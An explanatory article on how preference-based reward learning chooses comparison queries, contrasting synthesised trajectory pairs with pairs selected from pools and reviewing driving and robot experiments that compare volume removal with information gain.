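# Synthetic queries and real trajectories in preference learning

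## Preference queries and the two ways to choose them

Preference-based reward learning methods teach a machine what people want by asking them to compare examples of behaviour. A person watches two short clips, say of a simulated car changing lanes, and picks the better one. A program uses a series of these choices to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to any piece of behaviour. The machine then plans or trains to score highly under that function. Roboticists use the approach widely, and it is also the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to tune language models to people's judgements.

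Comparisons are popular because the alternatives are hard to use well. Few people can write down a reward function that captures everything they care about, or steer a robot arm with many joints well enough to demonstrate a task. Even when a demonstration is easy to give, it may not show what the person wants. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh et al., 2023) cites earlier research in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as they do and tended to prefer a more timid style.

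The drawback is that each answer to "A or B?" provides at most one bit of information, and methods that represent the reward with a neural network typically need tens of thousands of answers, according to Bıyık and colleagues. The choice of pairs therefore matters a good deal. A program can construct a pair from scratch, searching for the two clips whose comparison would be most informative, or it can pick the most useful pair from existing clips. Construction gives more freedom, but it can produce behavior that no car would show and no person can judge.

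### From a comparison to a belief about the reward

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. For a few seconds of driving, the states are the positions and speeds of the cars, and the actions are steering and acceleration. Most work on choosing queries summarises a trajectory ξ by a short list of features Φ(ξ), such as average speed and the smallest distance to another car. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of these features,

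R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ),

so that learning the reward means learning the weights ω. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, in *APReL*, a 2021 paper on a software library that gathers the main methods of this kind, assume a linear reward because it keeps the calculations tractable. The assumption is a strong one. In a mini-golf task with eight targets, a linear reward may need one feature per target (the distance to each), where a nonlinear reward could express every ranking of the targets with only the speed and angle of the shot.

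A preference query asks a person, the labeller, which of two trajectories is better. People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the program needs a model of how they err. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B | ω) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction, because only differences matter. Under this model, a larger reward difference also makes a question easier, whatever the two clips look like, which causes problems later. Some researchers use the probit model, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution and has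 almost the same S-shape.

Before any answers, the program holds a probability distribution over possible weights. Each answer changes it by Bayes' rule:

new belief in ω ∝ P(answer | query, ω) × old belief in ω.

Each answer raises the credibility of the weightings that made it likely and lowers that of the others. The resulting distribution over weightings is the reward posterior. Programs usually store it as a set of sampled weightings, and they treat the answers as independent once the weights are fixed.

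### Scoring a possible query

To choose a query, the program needs a score for how useful its answer is likely to be. Such a score is an acquisition function. The one with the clearest meaning is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward, in bits. Write p(ω) for the probability that a labeller with weights ω would pick A. Then

information gain = H(average of p(ω)) − average of H(p(ω)),

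where both averages run over the posterior and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a two-way answer, which peaks at one bit when p is one half.

The term before the minus sign measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the labeller's choice. The term after it measures how much of that uncertainty would remain if the weights were known, because the labeller's choices are noisy. A good query is therefore hard for the program to predict but easy for the labeller to answer. If the program paired a clip with itself, both terms would equal one bit and the gain would be zero.

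Older theory mostly assumed error-free answers. Under that assumption, the noise term vanishes and the gain is H(p), where p is the probability of one of the two answers. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) defines the gain this way. With human labellers, the noise term matters. Volume removal, an older score that favours pairs with equally likely answers, lacks this term, which is one reason it often selects two very similar clips.

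Programs usually maximise the score for the next answer alone. Planning the best sequence of questions is impractical because it is NP-hard, as Bıyık and colleagues note in their account of APReL.

An exact posterior is also infeasible to compute when the reward model is a neural network. A common substitute is ensemble disagreement, in which the program trains several reward models separately on the same answers and measures how much their predictions differ for a given pair. An earlier version of this idea is the query-by-committee algorithm that Freund and colleagues analysed, which draws two hypotheses at random from those that fit all the answers so far and requests a label only when they disagree. Ensembles take little effort or compute to build, but networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, in which case the disagreement score is low despite the error.

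### Constructing queries and selecting them

Whichever score it uses, the program can get candidate trajectories in two ways. In query synthesis, it constructs a new query by optimising or generating the trajectories. In pool-based selection, it scores queries made from a fixed set of existing trajectories and asks the one with the best score. The distinction comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses its own training examples. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) adds an intermediate case, stream-based sampling, in which examples arrive one at a time and the algorithm decides whether to ask about each one or discard it.

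Choosing which examples to label can by itself make a classifier much more accurate. Settles gives a toy problem with 400 points in two classes, where a classifier reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 randomly drawn labels and 90% when trained on 30 chosen ones. On sorting newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random selection and 81% with chosen examples. Both data sets came with known labels, so nobody had to label examples during the experiments.

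The division is less clear for trajectories than for posts or points, because a trajectory has many steps and can be realistic in only some respects. The table lists the main possibilities, from least to most constrained. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a rollout is a trajectory produced by running a policy. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers can write one from known physics or train one on recorded data.

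| Where the trajectories come from | What ties them to the environment | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freely optimised states | Nothing, unless the program adds a constraint or penalty | Cars can jump, overlap or pass through walls |
| Optimised actions passed through a dynamics model | The laws of motion in the model | Motion that is possible but that no driver would choose |
| Rollouts in a learned model | The recorded data behind the model, and the policy | Prediction errors that build up from step to step |
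| Real rollouts by the current agent | The environment itself | Only behaviour that the agent already produces |
| Logged data | The environment at the time of recording | Only what past drivers happened to do |

A program that optimises actions through a learned model can settle on actions that score highly but whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

The source of the trajectories is also separate from how the program chooses among them. APReL is pool-based because it ranks queries over a predefined set of trajectories, but those trajectories can come from a simulator, and a pool generated from random steering inputs will contain plenty of odd driving. Real rollouts can also be used without any ranking. Bıyık and colleagues describe a 2018 system for handing objects from a robot to a person that took its queries from the current policy's trajectories without optimising an acquisition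 function.

### Four pairs of driving clips

A small calculation shows what synthesis offers and where it leads. It involves no labeller, human or simulated, only the formulas above.

Suppose a clip has two features, progress along the road in units of ten metres and clearance from the nearest car in metres. The passenger is equally likely to be hurried, with weights (3, 1) on (progress, clearance), or cautious, with weights (1, 3). The table lists the feature differences, A minus B, for four pairs of clips.

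| Pair | Feature difference | Hurried passenger picks A | Cautious passenger picks A | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better on both counts | (1, 1) | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |
| Logged | (1, −0.2) | 94% | 60% | about 0.13 bits |
| Synthesised | (1, −1) | 88% | 12% | about 0.47 bits |
| Extreme | (3, −3) | 99.8% | 0.2% | about 0.98 bits |

In the synthesised pair, clip A covers ten metres more and passes one metre closer. The reward difference is 3 − 1 = 2 for the hurried passenger and 1 − 3 = −2 for the cautious one, so the logistic function gives probabilities of 88% and 12% that A is chosen. On average, A is chosen half the time, so the program has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. Noise accounts for 0.53 bits, leaving 0.47 bits that the answer is expected to provide about the weighting. If the labeller picks A, the probability of the hurried weighting rises from 50% to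 88%.

The logged pair is much less informative. Its reward differences are 2.8 and 0.4, so both passengers lean towards A, and the predicted probability of that answer is 77%. Answering A raises the probability of the hurried weighting only from 50% to 61%. It would take at least four answers of this kind to provide as much information as is expected from one answer to the synthesised pair. The log may contain no better pair if its drivers seldom gave up much clearance to get ahead.

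The pair (1, 1) is useless for a different reason. Everyone prefers more progress with more clearance, so the answer doesn't help identify which passenger is in the car.

As the program scales up the synthesised pair, the gain keeps rising towards one bit. For a difference of (k, −k), it is 0.16 bits at k = ½, 0.47 at k = 1, 0.87 at k = 2 and 0.98 at k = 3. An optimiser without constraints would keep increasing k, because nothing in the formula refers to roads, engines or other cars. If B passes the nearest car at a distance of three metres, then k = 3 requires A to touch that car. At k = 4, either A overlaps the car or B swings out further, perhaps off the road. A program that sets the states directly can produce any of these trajectories. Passing the actions through a dynamics model rules out teleporting cars, but it still allows ramming another vehicle or driving along the verge, since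 both are physically possible.

Under this model, making the difference more extreme adds little information beyond a certain point. Going from k = 2 to k = 3 adds only about 0.11 bits, so a program that capped the difference at 2 would lose little.

Even that small advantage depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a bigger reward difference makes a question easier. A labeller who sees one car pass through another may decide that the simulator is broken and answer at random, in which case the query gains nothing. A worse problem is that the linear reward may not hold for such extreme trajectories. For example, a hurried passenger may accept less clearance down to one metre but detest a collision. Shown the extreme pair, which is the most informative query on paper, this passenger picks B. The program gave that answer a probability of only 0.2% under the hurried weighting, so it now assigns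 almost all the probability to the cautious weighting, even though the passenger is hurried.

### Membership queries and the unreadable digits

The worry about synthesised questions is older than preference learning. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied how an algorithm can identify an unknown set by putting questions to an oracle, meaning any source of correct answers. In a membership query, the algorithm chooses any element and the oracle replies whether it belongs to the set. In her example, the elements are ordered pairs of poker hands, and the unknown set contains the pairs in which the first hand beats the second. A preference query is the same kind of comparison, with trajectories in place of hands. Poker is an easier case, however, because the rules determine the answer for every legal pair of hands.

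Eric Baum extended the idea to neural networks in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991), and he expected that a human expert could act as the oracle for most problems of interest. Baum and Lang tested the method in the early 1990s in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. It starts with one positive and one negative example. Somewhere on the straight line between them, the network's output must change, because the boundary of a hidden unit crosses the line there. The algorithm queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats to locate the crossing point. In a space of n dimensions, n such points fix the boundary of one hidden unit.

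The method did very well when the oracle was a computer. The computer answered from known functions, as a simulated user does in preference learning, and every point in the space had a definite answer. On random target networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, the algorithm found at least 197 of the hidden units in each of five trials. On two smaller targets, it reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while ordinary backpropagation had fitted only 90% of the training data after 150 hours.

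In 1992 Lang and Baum reported applying the algorithm to handwritten characters, with people answering its queries. The algorithm is designed to ask about points such as the one halfway between an image of a "5" and an image of a "7", which is a blend of the two. By Settles's account, many of the query images were artificial hybrids with no recognisable symbol or natural meaning. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe the queries as blurs midway between two digits and say that people's very inconsistent answers derailed the attempt.

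These short retellings give no error rates, so they show that the attempt failed but not how badly. They also point to different causes. Settles stresses that the images were unnatural. Angluin and colleagues add that people are generally inconsistent about the exact boundary of a concept. If so, labellers would also have disagreed about a real but sloppy digit halfway between a 5 and a 7. Midpoint search produces both problems, so their effects cannot be separated using the 1992 result.

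It also did not discredit synthesis in general. Settles contrasts it with a "robot scientist", described by King and colleagues in 2004, that composed its own laboratory experiments on yeast. Each query was a combination of a mutant and a growth medium. The label was whether the mutant thrived, so the query did not have to seem natural to a human annotator. Materials for the synthesised experiments cost a third as much as when the robot always ran the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as when it chose experiments at random.

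### Realism, relevance and answerability

The digits and the driving clips suggest three things to check about any query, and they come apart more often than one might expect.

A trajectory is realistic to the extent that it is likely to occur in the environment. A car cannot pass through another car, while a car that weaves across four lanes may obey every law of motion and still be very unlikely. Unrealistic trajectories do not always make a question hard to answer, since most people could say whether they prefer a car passing through another or a clean overtake. But it is unclear what the program can learn about real traffic from the answer.

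A query can also be realistic but irrelevant to the task, like a recorded clip of someone reversing into a garage when the task is motorway driving. Freund and colleagues give a mathematical example in which an algorithm has to learn two unknown thresholds, each between 0 and 1, and half of the future examples depend on each. Asking about the midpoint of the remaining interval for either threshold yields one bit of information, the maximum. An algorithm can therefore gain the maximum from every query while always asking about the same threshold, but its error rate never falls below a fixed level because it learns nothing about the other one. Information gain alone does not account for how often each kind of example occurs. Freund and colleagues instead filter queries from a stream of naturally occurring examples, and they prove that for some problems the error then falls exponentially with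 the number of queries. The proof assumes error-free answers, so it does not transfer directly to human preferences.

A query can be relevant to a reward function because it lies near the recorded data, or because it lies near the behaviour that an agent will show once it optimises the learned reward. These can be far apart; for example, logs of timid drivers provide little information about a policy that has learned to overtake. Relevance also depends on the goal. If the goal is only to find the best trajectory in one fixed environment, answers used to learn accurate rewards for mediocre trajectories are wasted. Bıyık and colleagues point to work from 2020 that found the best trajectory with fewer queries by aiming for it directly.

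Even real clips can be impossible for a person to compare. Two ordinary lane changes that differ by a few centimetres are realistic and relevant, but nobody can choose between them. One response is to let people decline. APReL accepts "About Equal" as an answer, and Angluin and colleagues studied algorithms whose oracle may reply "I don't know". They reasoned that if a person cannot classify a blur between a 5 and a 7, it does not matter how the finished classifier labels it. That argument is weaker for learned rewards because an agent, unlike a classifier, seeks out inputs that score highly, and these may include trajectories the labeller could not judge.

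## Optimised and pre-sampled trajectory pairs in a driving simulator

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) built driving queries from scratch. For each query, a program chose where two cars start, what one of them does, and two ways for the other to respond. It searched for the query whose answer would rule out the most reward functions. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the same work in more detail.

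The search took between one and three minutes to compute each query. A year later, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, replaced it with selection from half a million randomly generated pairs, and each query then took about five seconds.

### Searching for the best pair

Both clips in a query start from the same state, and the other car takes the same actions in both. Only the actions of the labeller's car differ, so a preference cannot be due to heavier traffic in one clip.

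The reward is a weighted sum of five hand-designed features. Two are bell-shaped functions of distance that rise as the car nears the edge of the road or the boundary of its lane. The other three measure the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, the car's heading relative to the road, and its closeness to the other car. The program adds up each feature over the clip. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which clip has the higher reward, so the program confines the weights to a ball of radius one and starts with a uniform distribution over that ball.

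After each answer, the program draws a new sample of weightings from the reward posterior using a random-walk method called adaptive Metropolis. To speed this up, it replaces the logistic function in Bayes' rule with a simpler function of similar shape. Weightings that agree with the answer keep all their probability mass, and those that disagree lose mass exponentially. For example, a weighting that put the rejected clip ahead by 2 keeps 14% of its mass, compared with 12% under the logistic function.

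The acquisition function is volume removal. If the labeller picks clip A, Bayes' rule multiplies the mass at each weighting ω by p(ω), the probability that someone with those weights would pick A. The total mass, which the program does not rescale to one, then shrinks by the average of 1 − p(ω). If the labeller picks B, it shrinks by the average of p(ω). The program can't know which answer it will get, so it counts on the smaller loss:

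volume removal = min{average of 1 − p(ω), average of p(ω)},

where both averages run over the posterior.

The score is thus the predicted probability of the less likely answer, and it cannot exceed one half. In the worked example above, the pair of driving clips in which A is better on both counts scores 0.02, the logged pair scores 0.23, and the synthesised and extreme pairs both score 0.5. Exaggerating the synthesised pair would therefore raise its information gain but not its volume removal score. However, volume removal also gives 0.5 to a pair of identical clips, a flaw that later led researchers to replace it.

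The program maximises this score by following its gradient. A small change in steering at one moment alters the car's later positions and speeds, and therefore the features and the score. The program uses the equations of motion to compute how the score changes with the starting state and every control input, and adjusts them all together until no small change raises the score.

Each driving clip lasts five time steps, and each car has two controls, steering and acceleration, so one sequence of actions consists of ten numbers. A query requires three sequences, one for the other car and one for each clip, so the search covers 30 numbers plus the starting state.

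The score does not favour ordinary driving. Sadigh treats this as an advantage because the program can create situations that are rare on the road, such as a moral dilemma in which the driver must choose between two bad outcomes. The search also controls the other car, so that car can behave as oddly as the labeller's own.

### What the convergence result promises

Sadigh and colleagues also proved that picking the query with the highest volume removal each time removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy would, provided the program asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. An adaptive strategy may use every answer so far to plan the next question. To reach 95% of the best strategy's result, the program would need about three times as many questions. The proof relies on the fact that the same question removes less volume when asked later.

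The bound holds only if labellers err exactly as the logistic model predicts and the program updates its posterior with that same model. The simplified update does not meet the second condition. The proof also ignores errors from representing the posterior by samples and from a gradient search that stops at a local optimum, where small changes no longer help but a better query exists elsewhere. Sadigh therefore writes that one can't make strict convergence claims about the program in general. Even a perfect search might make little progress, because the bound compares the program only with the best strategy for the available trajectories, and that strategy also does badly if those trajectories allow few informative comparisons.

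### Tests with a simulated user and with people

In the main experiment, a simulated user answered queries without error, using a hidden set of weights. The researchers measured the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the hidden ones. The average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the sampled weights all point in the same direction as the hidden ones.

Sadigh and colleagues compared synthesis with two alternatives. The non-active baseline picked a scenario at random, drew two weightings from the posterior, and showed the best trajectory under each. They considered pairs of completely random trajectories too weak a baseline. The other alternative kept the volume removal score but searched a sampled set of queries instead of the continuous space.

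Synthesis learned the weights significantly better than both the non-active baseline (t = 122.4) and the sampled set (t = 35.4), with p < 0.0001 in both cases. These figures indicate a consistent difference, but they don't measure how many questions synthesis saved. The tests had 1,999 degrees of freedom, which implies 2,000 paired measurements. If many of these were successive points on the same learning curves, they were not independent and the t-values overstate the evidence.

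A further simulation helps explain why synthesis did better than sampling. In it, the programs chose feature differences directly, without having to find trajectories that produce them. Active choice still helped, but synthesis no longer beat the sampled set. With only five features, a sampled set can cover the possible differences well, and searching a list can't get stuck at a local optimum. So synthesis seems to have the advantage because it finds control inputs that lead to useful feature differences, which random sampling may miss.

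The same researchers then ran a laboratory study in which each participant answered ten queries. The program started from a reference distribution over the weights instead of a uniform one, and adjusted it to each person. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, driving produced by the learned weights, a slightly altered version and a heavily altered version. Comparison with the slightly altered version was the harder test, since it checked whether the learned weights were at least better than similar ones.

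People preferred the driving produced by the learned weights. However, the weights learned for most of them were very similar, so the study does not show that the method can capture individual driving styles. Sadigh attributes this similarity to limitations of the features and the simulator. The shared starting distribution may also have contributed, since ten answers might not change it much. The study did not compare synthesised queries with any other kind, so the only evidence that synthesised queries are better comes from the simulated user.

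### Half a million random pairs

A program that generates one query at a time must sample the posterior and repeat its search after every answer, while the person waits. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) synthesised queries this way in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, and participants in their user study raised concerns about the speed.

Bıyık and Sadigh had their program choose ten questions at once. The person can answer all ten without a pause, and several people with similar preferences can share them. But the program chooses the tenth question before it has the first nine answers, so it generally needs more questions to learn the same weights.

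Gradient search is a poor way to produce a batch. Small changes to the controls barely change a query's score, so repeated searches can end at nearly the same pair of clips. The researchers instead generated 500,000 pairs in advance by sampling the simulator's inputs at random, and stored the feature difference of each pair. For every batch, the program draws 1,000 weightings from the posterior, scores the stored pairs, keeps the 200 best and picks ten of those. Checking every possible set of ten is out of the question, as there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ of them. The 2018 paper tests four shortcuts:

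- Greedy selection takes the ten pairs with the highest scores, even if they are near-duplicates.
- Medoid selection sorts the 200 pairs into ten clusters by feature difference and takes the most central pair of each. It uses an existing pair because no feasible trajectories may produce the exact average of a cluster.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same but considers only pairs on the outer boundary of the 200, which spreads the questions further apart.
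- Successive elimination finds the two most similar pairs, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, the later journal version, replaced volume removal with information gain in its simulations and added a fifth method. It uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours dissimilar items. In its simplest form, the weight of a set of two queries is

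q₁² q₂² (1 − s²),

where q₁ and q₂ are their information gains and s is their similarity, which is 1 for identical feature differences and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With equal information gains, two queries with a similarity of 0.1 get about five times the weight of two with a similarity of 0.9. The program builds its batch one query at a time, always adding the one that raises the weight of the set the most.

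This method learned significantly faster than the others in four of five simulated tasks. Successive elimination did best in the fifth, Lunar Lander, where the labeller judges attempts to land a spacecraft. Greedy selection came last overall. For each task, the researchers tested 100 random reward functions with a simulated user who made no errors and answered 60 queries, or 90 in Lunar Lander.

### Seconds per query

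The table gives the average computing time per query. The pool column is for successive elimination, though the four methods from 2018 differed little.

| Task | Synthesised, 2018 | Selected from the pool, 2018 | Synthesised, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 s | 5.5 s | 36.4 s |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 s | 4.1 s | 69.4 s |
| Mountain Car (driving up a hill to a flag) | 96.4 s | 3.8 s | not included |
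| Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot) | 188.9 s | 4.1 s | 146.3 s |
| Tosser (throwing an object at baskets) | 149.3 s | 3.9 s | 46.2 s |

At the 2018 speeds, a person answering 150 driving questions would wait about 3.3 hours for synthesised queries and 14 minutes for selected ones. In the 2024 experiments, selection took between 2.9 and 3.7 seconds per query. Biyik and colleagues left synthesis out of a sixth task, with a Fetch robot arm, because it could not produce queries in a reasonable time. They also shortened the other tasks to keep the search manageable, since every extra time step adds control inputs for both clips.

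The slow program in these comparisons searches a continuous space for one query at a time, while the fast one selects ten at a time from a pool. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that changing both things at once could bias the timings, but argue that selecting single queries from the pool would still be slow because the program would have to sample the posterior and score the pool after every answer.

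The later timings support this, at least for driving. Biyik and colleagues calculated the time per query by dividing the time for a batch by ten, so each batch took roughly 30 to 35 seconds. All the batch methods took about the same time, which suggests that they spent most of it on the sampling and scoring they share. Picking a single query from the pool might therefore take around 30 seconds, not much less than the 36 seconds needed to synthesise one in the driving task. In that task, most of the time saved comes from asking queries in batches. In Swimmer, where synthesis took 146 seconds, the pool itself would also save a lot of time.

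### Losing the best query

A random pool will almost never contain the best possible query, and how much this matters depends on the task. If the program draws 500,000 pairs independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one is in the top 0.001% of all pairs generated this way. But that percentile is relative only to other random pairs. If random inputs almost never lead to an informative comparison, even a pair in the top 0.001% may be far worse than what a good search would find.

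Bıyık and Sadigh extended the convergence bound to greedy selection and successive elimination. The bound doesn't settle this question, because it ignores any error from sampling the inputs and so in effect assumes that the best query is in the pool. It is also ten times looser for batches of ten, since the proof counts only the highest-scoring query in each batch.

The experimental results were mixed. In an artificial system where the control inputs were themselves the features, synthesising queries one at a time needed the fewest questions, as one would expect when the search is easy. In Lunar Lander and Tosser, synthesis performed poorly in both 2018 and 2024, and the batch methods did better even with the same number of questions. The researchers think the gradient search failed in these tasks. Gradient search can get stuck in a local optimum and miss a theoretically better query, while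 choosing from a list of half a million pairs avoids this problem.

### Random inputs are not recorded behaviour

The trajectories in these experiments' pools were generated from random actions, not chosen by a driver or trained agent. Like synthesised trajectories, they obey the simulator's equations of motion. Bıyık and Sadigh made the clips somewhat more realistic by fixing the other car's actions, which the 2017 search could vary, but the labeller's car still received random inputs.

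Biyik and colleagues argue that comparisons between poor trajectories can reveal the true reward weights, even if the pool contains no successful ones, as long as the queries cover the feature space well. This is correct if the reward is linear in the chosen features. In that case, comparing two bad landings, one more tilted than the other, provides information about tilt that applies equally to good landings. But if people mind tilt only when the lander is about to touch down gently, a pool full of crashes will give the wrong weight. Covering feature differences well is therefore a weaker property than covering the states that a good policy would visit.

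Trajectories that an agent or a person actually produced are more realistic, but comparisons between them may provide little information about the reward, as with the logged pair in the worked example. A driver's steering depends on the road ahead and on what she did a moment earlier, so recorded trips contain combinations of speed, position and traffic that occur together in real driving.

### What people made of the selected queries

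Ten people who had never used the simulators answered 150 queries each in the driving and Tosser tasks. Successive elimination with volume removal selected the queries in batches of ten. Bıyık and Sadigh reported that 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving when they fixed the car's speed and let the program optimise only the steering, and that about 100 were enough for reasonable convergence in Tosser. They judged the resulting behaviour themselves. They did not test random or synthesised queries on the same people, so the study shows that selected pairs can work with human labellers but not that they work better.

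Participants in the driving task were told to aim for safe and efficient driving, and most ended up with similar weights, as in 2017, but two did not. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near misses and was willing to accept them to keep up speed. The program's estimates of these two people's weights were also less certain. A collision in a simple two-dimensional simulator evidently doesn't mean the same thing to everyone, and the program cannot distinguish a real tolerance for crashes from a different interpretation of what the simulator shows.

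In Tosser, participants could choose either of two baskets as the target, and the program learned different weights for those who chose the near one and those who chose the far one. Some who chose the far basket preferred a long throw that missed both baskets to one that landed in the near basket, because they saw the long throw as an attempt at the right target. Others were unsure how to answer when a clip showed the object landing between the baskets, and the program's estimates of their weights remained much less certain.

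## Questions that robot users can answer

Some participants in the 2018 Tosser study struggled to choose when the object landed between the baskets, and volume removal does not penalize such questions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed that even two identical clips get the highest possible volume removal score. They proposed using information gain instead and tested both scores on simulated users and on people.

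Their opening example is a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. Any preferred speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal can lead the program to compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, because the answer splits the range in half. Comparing 2 with 8 splits it at the same point and is far easier to answer. Suppose someone prefers 3 metres per second, and the reward falls by one for each metre per second away from that. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this person picks the better option 55% of the time in the first question and 98% of the time in the second.

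### Why identical clips get the top score

Suppose two reward functions each start with a probability of 0.5. The table compares a pair of identical clips with a pair that most people could confidently choose between under either reward.

| | Identical clips | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of answer A under the first reward | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of answer A under the second reward | 50% | 10% |
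| Mass left on each reward after answer A | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.05 |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Information gain | 0 bits | about 0.53 bits |

Either answer to the identical pair halves the mass on both rewards, so volume removal is 0.5, but the two rewards are still equally likely. Answer A to the clear pair also removes half the total mass, but it leaves the first reward nine times as likely as the second. Volume removal measures only how much total mass disappears, not whether one reward loses more than the other.

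Information gain differs between the two pairs because it subtracts the labeller's own uncertainty, which is the full 1 bit for the identical pair but only about 0.47 bits for the clear pair.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that no query scores higher on volume removal than the identical pair. Many informative queries, including the clear pair here, score just as high, so a program that maximises this score may still ask good questions, though partly by luck.

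### Stronger searches and larger pools

The 2017 driving program worked reasonably well despite this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search, which tends to stop at a local optimum before it reaches an identical pair. When control inputs are continuous, the program can always produce an identical pair by giving the car the same steering and acceleration in both clips, so a stronger optimiser is more likely to find one. A small pool of clearly different trajectories contains no such pair.

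A large pool offers less protection because it is likely to contain near-duplicates. Suppose the reward difference between two almost identical clips is 0.01 under one reward and 0.02 under the other. Their volume removal score is 0.496. A clear pair with answer probabilities of 92% under one reward and 10% under the other scores 0.49 because it is slightly unbalanced. The program would pick the near-duplicates, whose answer provides about 0.000005 bits of information, over the clear pair, whose answer provides 0.56 bits.

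Random control inputs probably add to the problem. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) that most trajectories generated this way are uninteresting. In Driver, the car typically moves slightly forward and backward, and in Tosser, the robot often fails to hit the object. Two misses can look much the same even if their control inputs differ.

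### The "About Equal" answer

One remedy is to let people say that they can't choose. The 2019 paper extends the Bradley–Terry model with a number δ, the smallest reward difference that a person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)])),

and likewise for B. The remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With δ = 0, nobody ever gives that answer and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With δ = 1, the value in the experiments, people call identical clips about equal 46% of the time. This falls to 22% for a reward difference of 2 and 4% for a difference of 4.

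Volume removal is highest when all possible answers are equally likely. When users can also answer "About Equal", two identical clips no longer get the top score, because that answer is more likely than either of the other two. Their score is still high.

"About Equal" can also be very informative. The hurried passenger has weights (3, 1) on progress and clearance, and the cautious one has weights (1, 3). If clip A covers ten metres more than clip B but passes three metres closer to the nearest car, the hurried passenger values the clips equally, while the cautious one prefers B by a reward difference of 8. If the two passengers are equally likely beforehand, an answer of "About Equal" raises the probability that the passenger is the hurried one from 50% to 99.8%. The same answer about two identical clips would leave the probabilities at 50%.

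The simulations support this. When the program threw away "About Equal" answers instead of learning from them, it learned more slowly in three of four tasks. The option also helped when the program had to estimate δ for simulated users whose δ ranged from 0 to 2. But the human participants in the 2019 study always had to choose A or B, so only simulated users tested this option.

### Results with simulated users

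Bıyık and colleagues ran simulations in four tasks: Driver, Tosser, reaching past obstacles with a Fetch robot arm, and an artificial linear system. In each task, they drew 100 random weightings and simulated a user who answered with the errors that the response model predicts. They used each score to choose from 500,000 pairs generated with random actions, as in the batch experiments.

Information gain learned the weights significantly faster in all four tasks, with and without the "About Equal" option. Bıyık and colleagues also counted the average number of wrong answers and "About Equal" answers:

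| Task | Wrong answers, forced choice: information gain | Wrong answers, forced choice: volume removal | Wrong / "About Equal" answers with the option: information gain | Wrong / "About Equal" answers with the option: volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 / 6.3 | 2.8 / 11.4 |
| Driver | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 / 9.0 | 2.2 / 11.0 |
| Tosser | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 / 8.8 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
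| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 / 9.1 | 2.1 / 11.3 |

Information gain reduced wrong answers most in the early questions, when the program has the least information about the user. But it was only slightly better than random selection on this measure, so most of the improvement in ease came from eliminating volume removal's bias toward near-ties.

The researchers repeated the learning comparison without the pool, optimising over continuous actions in every task except Fetch, where the search would have taken too long. Information gain again outperformed volume removal. Both scores used the same source of trajectories in each experiment, so the advantage comes from the score, and the results do not show whether synthesis or selection is better.

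### Results with people

Fifteen people answered questions about Driver and Tosser, and twelve answered questions about a Fetch robot. Before starting, they ranked plain-language descriptions of each task's features, a step meant to make their answers more consistent. Each person then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, without knowing which was which. The candidate questions again came from a pool of randomly generated pairs.

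After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and said whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005), though the test may overstate the evidence because many of the ratings came from the same people. Volume removal still produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart, even though the program was choosing from a pool. The difference between the methods in how often this happened was significant in Driver and Tosser but not with the Fetch robot.

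At the end of the Driver and Tosser sessions, participants compared two trajectories, one optimised for the weights learned with information gain and the other for those learned with volume removal. They significantly preferred the information gain trajectory (p < 0.05). This shows that the program learned more about what people wanted from 15 information gain questions than from 15 volume removal questions. The study did not include random questions, so the small advantage over random selection in the simulations remains untested with people.

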